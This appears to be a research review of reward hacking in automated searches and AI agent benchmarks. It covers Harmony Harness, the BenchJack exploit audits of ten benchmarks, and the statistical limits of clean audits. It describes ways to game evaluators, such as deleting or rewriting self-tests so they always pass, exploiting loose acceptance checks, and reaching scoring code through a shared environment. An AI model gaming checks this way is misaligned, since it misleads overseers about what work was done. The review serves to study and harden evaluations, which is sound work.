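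An exact length check would reject the project's best policy, which keeps tokens in chunks of 20. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens, discarding 88% leaves a budget of 491 tokens, which isn't a multiple of 20. Poudel and colleagues therefore require only that the positions returned by a chunk-based policy be valid and distinct, and that their number be above zero and the same across a batch. A policy that kept the whole cache could meet those conditions, so the looser rule is safe only if the search can't change the code that selects the chunks. A maximum of one chunk above the budget would rule out such a policy without rejecting the best one.

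The study also shows that a limited search gives little assurance against gaming, because it can miss good solutions and still find a loophole that is only a small edit away. Two of the five runs found the exploit. Over the 2,500 iterations in all five runs, no candidate used the signal that contributes most to the best policy's advantage over simpler versions of itself, although the interface offered it.

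### A perfect score in Harmony Harness

Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, evolved agent harnesses to write code that both works and resists attacks. They report that one score of 100/100/100 came from reward hacking. They conclude from this that any acceptance rule that relies only on feedback from the search tasks is exploitable, including their own, and that people need to validate the results on held-out tasks. One case can't prove such a general claim. It also isn't direct evidence about revised evaluators, since nothing indicates that the evaluator had been patched before the hack.

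In the Harmony Harness experiments, held-out results show how much a search score can overstate progress. On one benchmark, a competing method that combined functionality and security into a single score raised security by 20 percentage points on the tasks that guided the search, but did not raise it on unfamiliar tasks. Harmony Harness gained 36.6 points on the search tasks and 20.0 on the unfamiliar ones. Each set had only 30 tasks, and ordinary overfitting could explain the smaller gains on unfamiliar tasks without any exploits.

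Yu and colleagues also designed their system to close one loophole. A harness contains self-tests that the search can edit, so the easiest way to pass a failing test is to delete it. The system therefore rejects a new harness if any named test assertion from its parent is missing. A search could still keep the assertion and change the code around it so that it always holds.

### Three rounds of attack and repair

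In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often patches hold, which cases like these don't show. They used ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, covering tasks such as programming and web browsing. Their system, BenchJack, has a coding agent audit each benchmark. The agent maps how the benchmark computes its scores, looks for eight classes of flaw, and builds an exploit that earns the highest possible score without doing the tasks. The exploit must go through the benchmark's official entry point and use only information and actions available to a model during a normal test.

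BenchJack found 219 flaws across ten benchmarks and built a working exploit for each benchmark, nine of which achieved nearly perfect scores. Wang, Li and colleagues then had another coding agent patch the benchmarks, which reduced the original exploits' success rates to almost zero in nearly every case. But when BenchJack audited the patched benchmarks afresh, the share of tasks it could hack had fallen by more than half on only four of them.

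The other six benchmarks are the best direct evidence that exploits return. They also show that testing a patch only on the exploit that prompted it is misleading, because nearly all the patches passed that test.

The four benchmarks that improved were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. Wang, Li and colleagues patched and audited them over three rounds, and the share of tasks that BenchJack found hackable fell every round. It ended at zero on WebArena and OSWorld and below 10% on the other two.

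SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were among the benchmarks that stayed open to attack. Wang, Li and colleagues blame their basic design. If the agent and the evaluator share an environment, the agent can also reach any patch made inside it. The remedy is to move the scoring outside that environment, as Farahbakhsh and colleagues did.

This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't cleanly separate the benchmarks that improved from those that didn't. SWE-bench Pro was among the four that improved, although poor separation between agent and evaluator was one of its main flaws too. The four were also included in the three-round experiment because a single patch had already helped them, so their results are not typical of benchmarks.

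Progress may have been so fast at first because most of the flaws BenchJack found affected either a single task or the entire benchmark. Fixing one benchmark-wide flaw can sharply reduce the hack rate, after which the remaining flaws are fixed task by task. For WebArena, which has 812 tasks, that work could have taken much longer than it did.

A low hack rate doesn't show that a benchmark still accepts good solutions, since a patch that is too strict also lowers the rate. BenchJack looks for exploits that do none of the work, so its audits could miss a candidate that does most of the work legitimately and cheats on the rest. Such candidates are a serious concern in an automated search. For example, an inflated circle packing may be an excellent packing with slightly enlarged circles.

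### What a clean audit can establish

When an auditor finds no further exploit, any that remain are beyond what it could find with the time and methods it had. The evaluator is sound only if no exploit exists, and failed attacks can't prove that, however many there are.

Repeating the audit helps less than one might expect. Suppose that there is a 50% chance that a patched evaluator still has a loophole, and that an audit would find it half the time. If the audits are independent, three clean ones reduce the chance of a remaining loophole to

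$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5^3}{0.5 \times 0.5^3 + 0.5} \approx 11\%.$$

Now suppose that the remaining loophole, if there is one, has an even chance of being of a kind that this auditor never notices. After three clean audits, the chance that it is there is

$$\frac{0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.5^3}{0.25 + 0.25 \times 0.5^3 + 0.5} = 36\%.$$

Further audits by the same auditor can never bring this below a third, because they provide no evidence about the kind of loophole the auditor can't detect.

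Blind spots of this sort are a particular worry when the same model attacks and repairs the evaluator. In the BenchJack experiments, Claude Code did both, and the loop could end when it no longer found a working exploit. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that evaluators and the models trained against them often adapt to each other until they share blind spots. They propose this as part of an explanation of reward hacking, not as a measured result, but the same could happen between an auditor and a patching agent.

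People can measure an auditor's strength by planting loopholes in the evaluator and counting how many the auditor finds. If the auditor misses 4 of 20, a clean audit is fairly good evidence that the evaluator has no loopholes like the planted ones. Like an anchor, this method covers only the kinds of case that somebody thought to include.

Comparing the findings of two different auditors also gives a rough estimate of how many loopholes remain. Suppose auditor A finds 20 loopholes, auditor B finds 15, and 10 of these were found by both. B found half of A's loopholes, so B's 15 are probably about half of the total, which would then be about 30. Together the auditors found 25, leaving about 5. If both tend to miss the same kinds of loophole, the number remaining is higher.

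An evaluator can have some loopholes left, as long as the team's own search can't exploit them. A clean audit is good evidence of this only if the auditor is at least as strong as the search. A few dozen audit attempts are a weak test when the search will try thousands of candidates and build on every partial success. The audit also stops being good evidence when the team switches to a better model or a longer run, so it makes sense to repeat it then, with the new model as the attacker.
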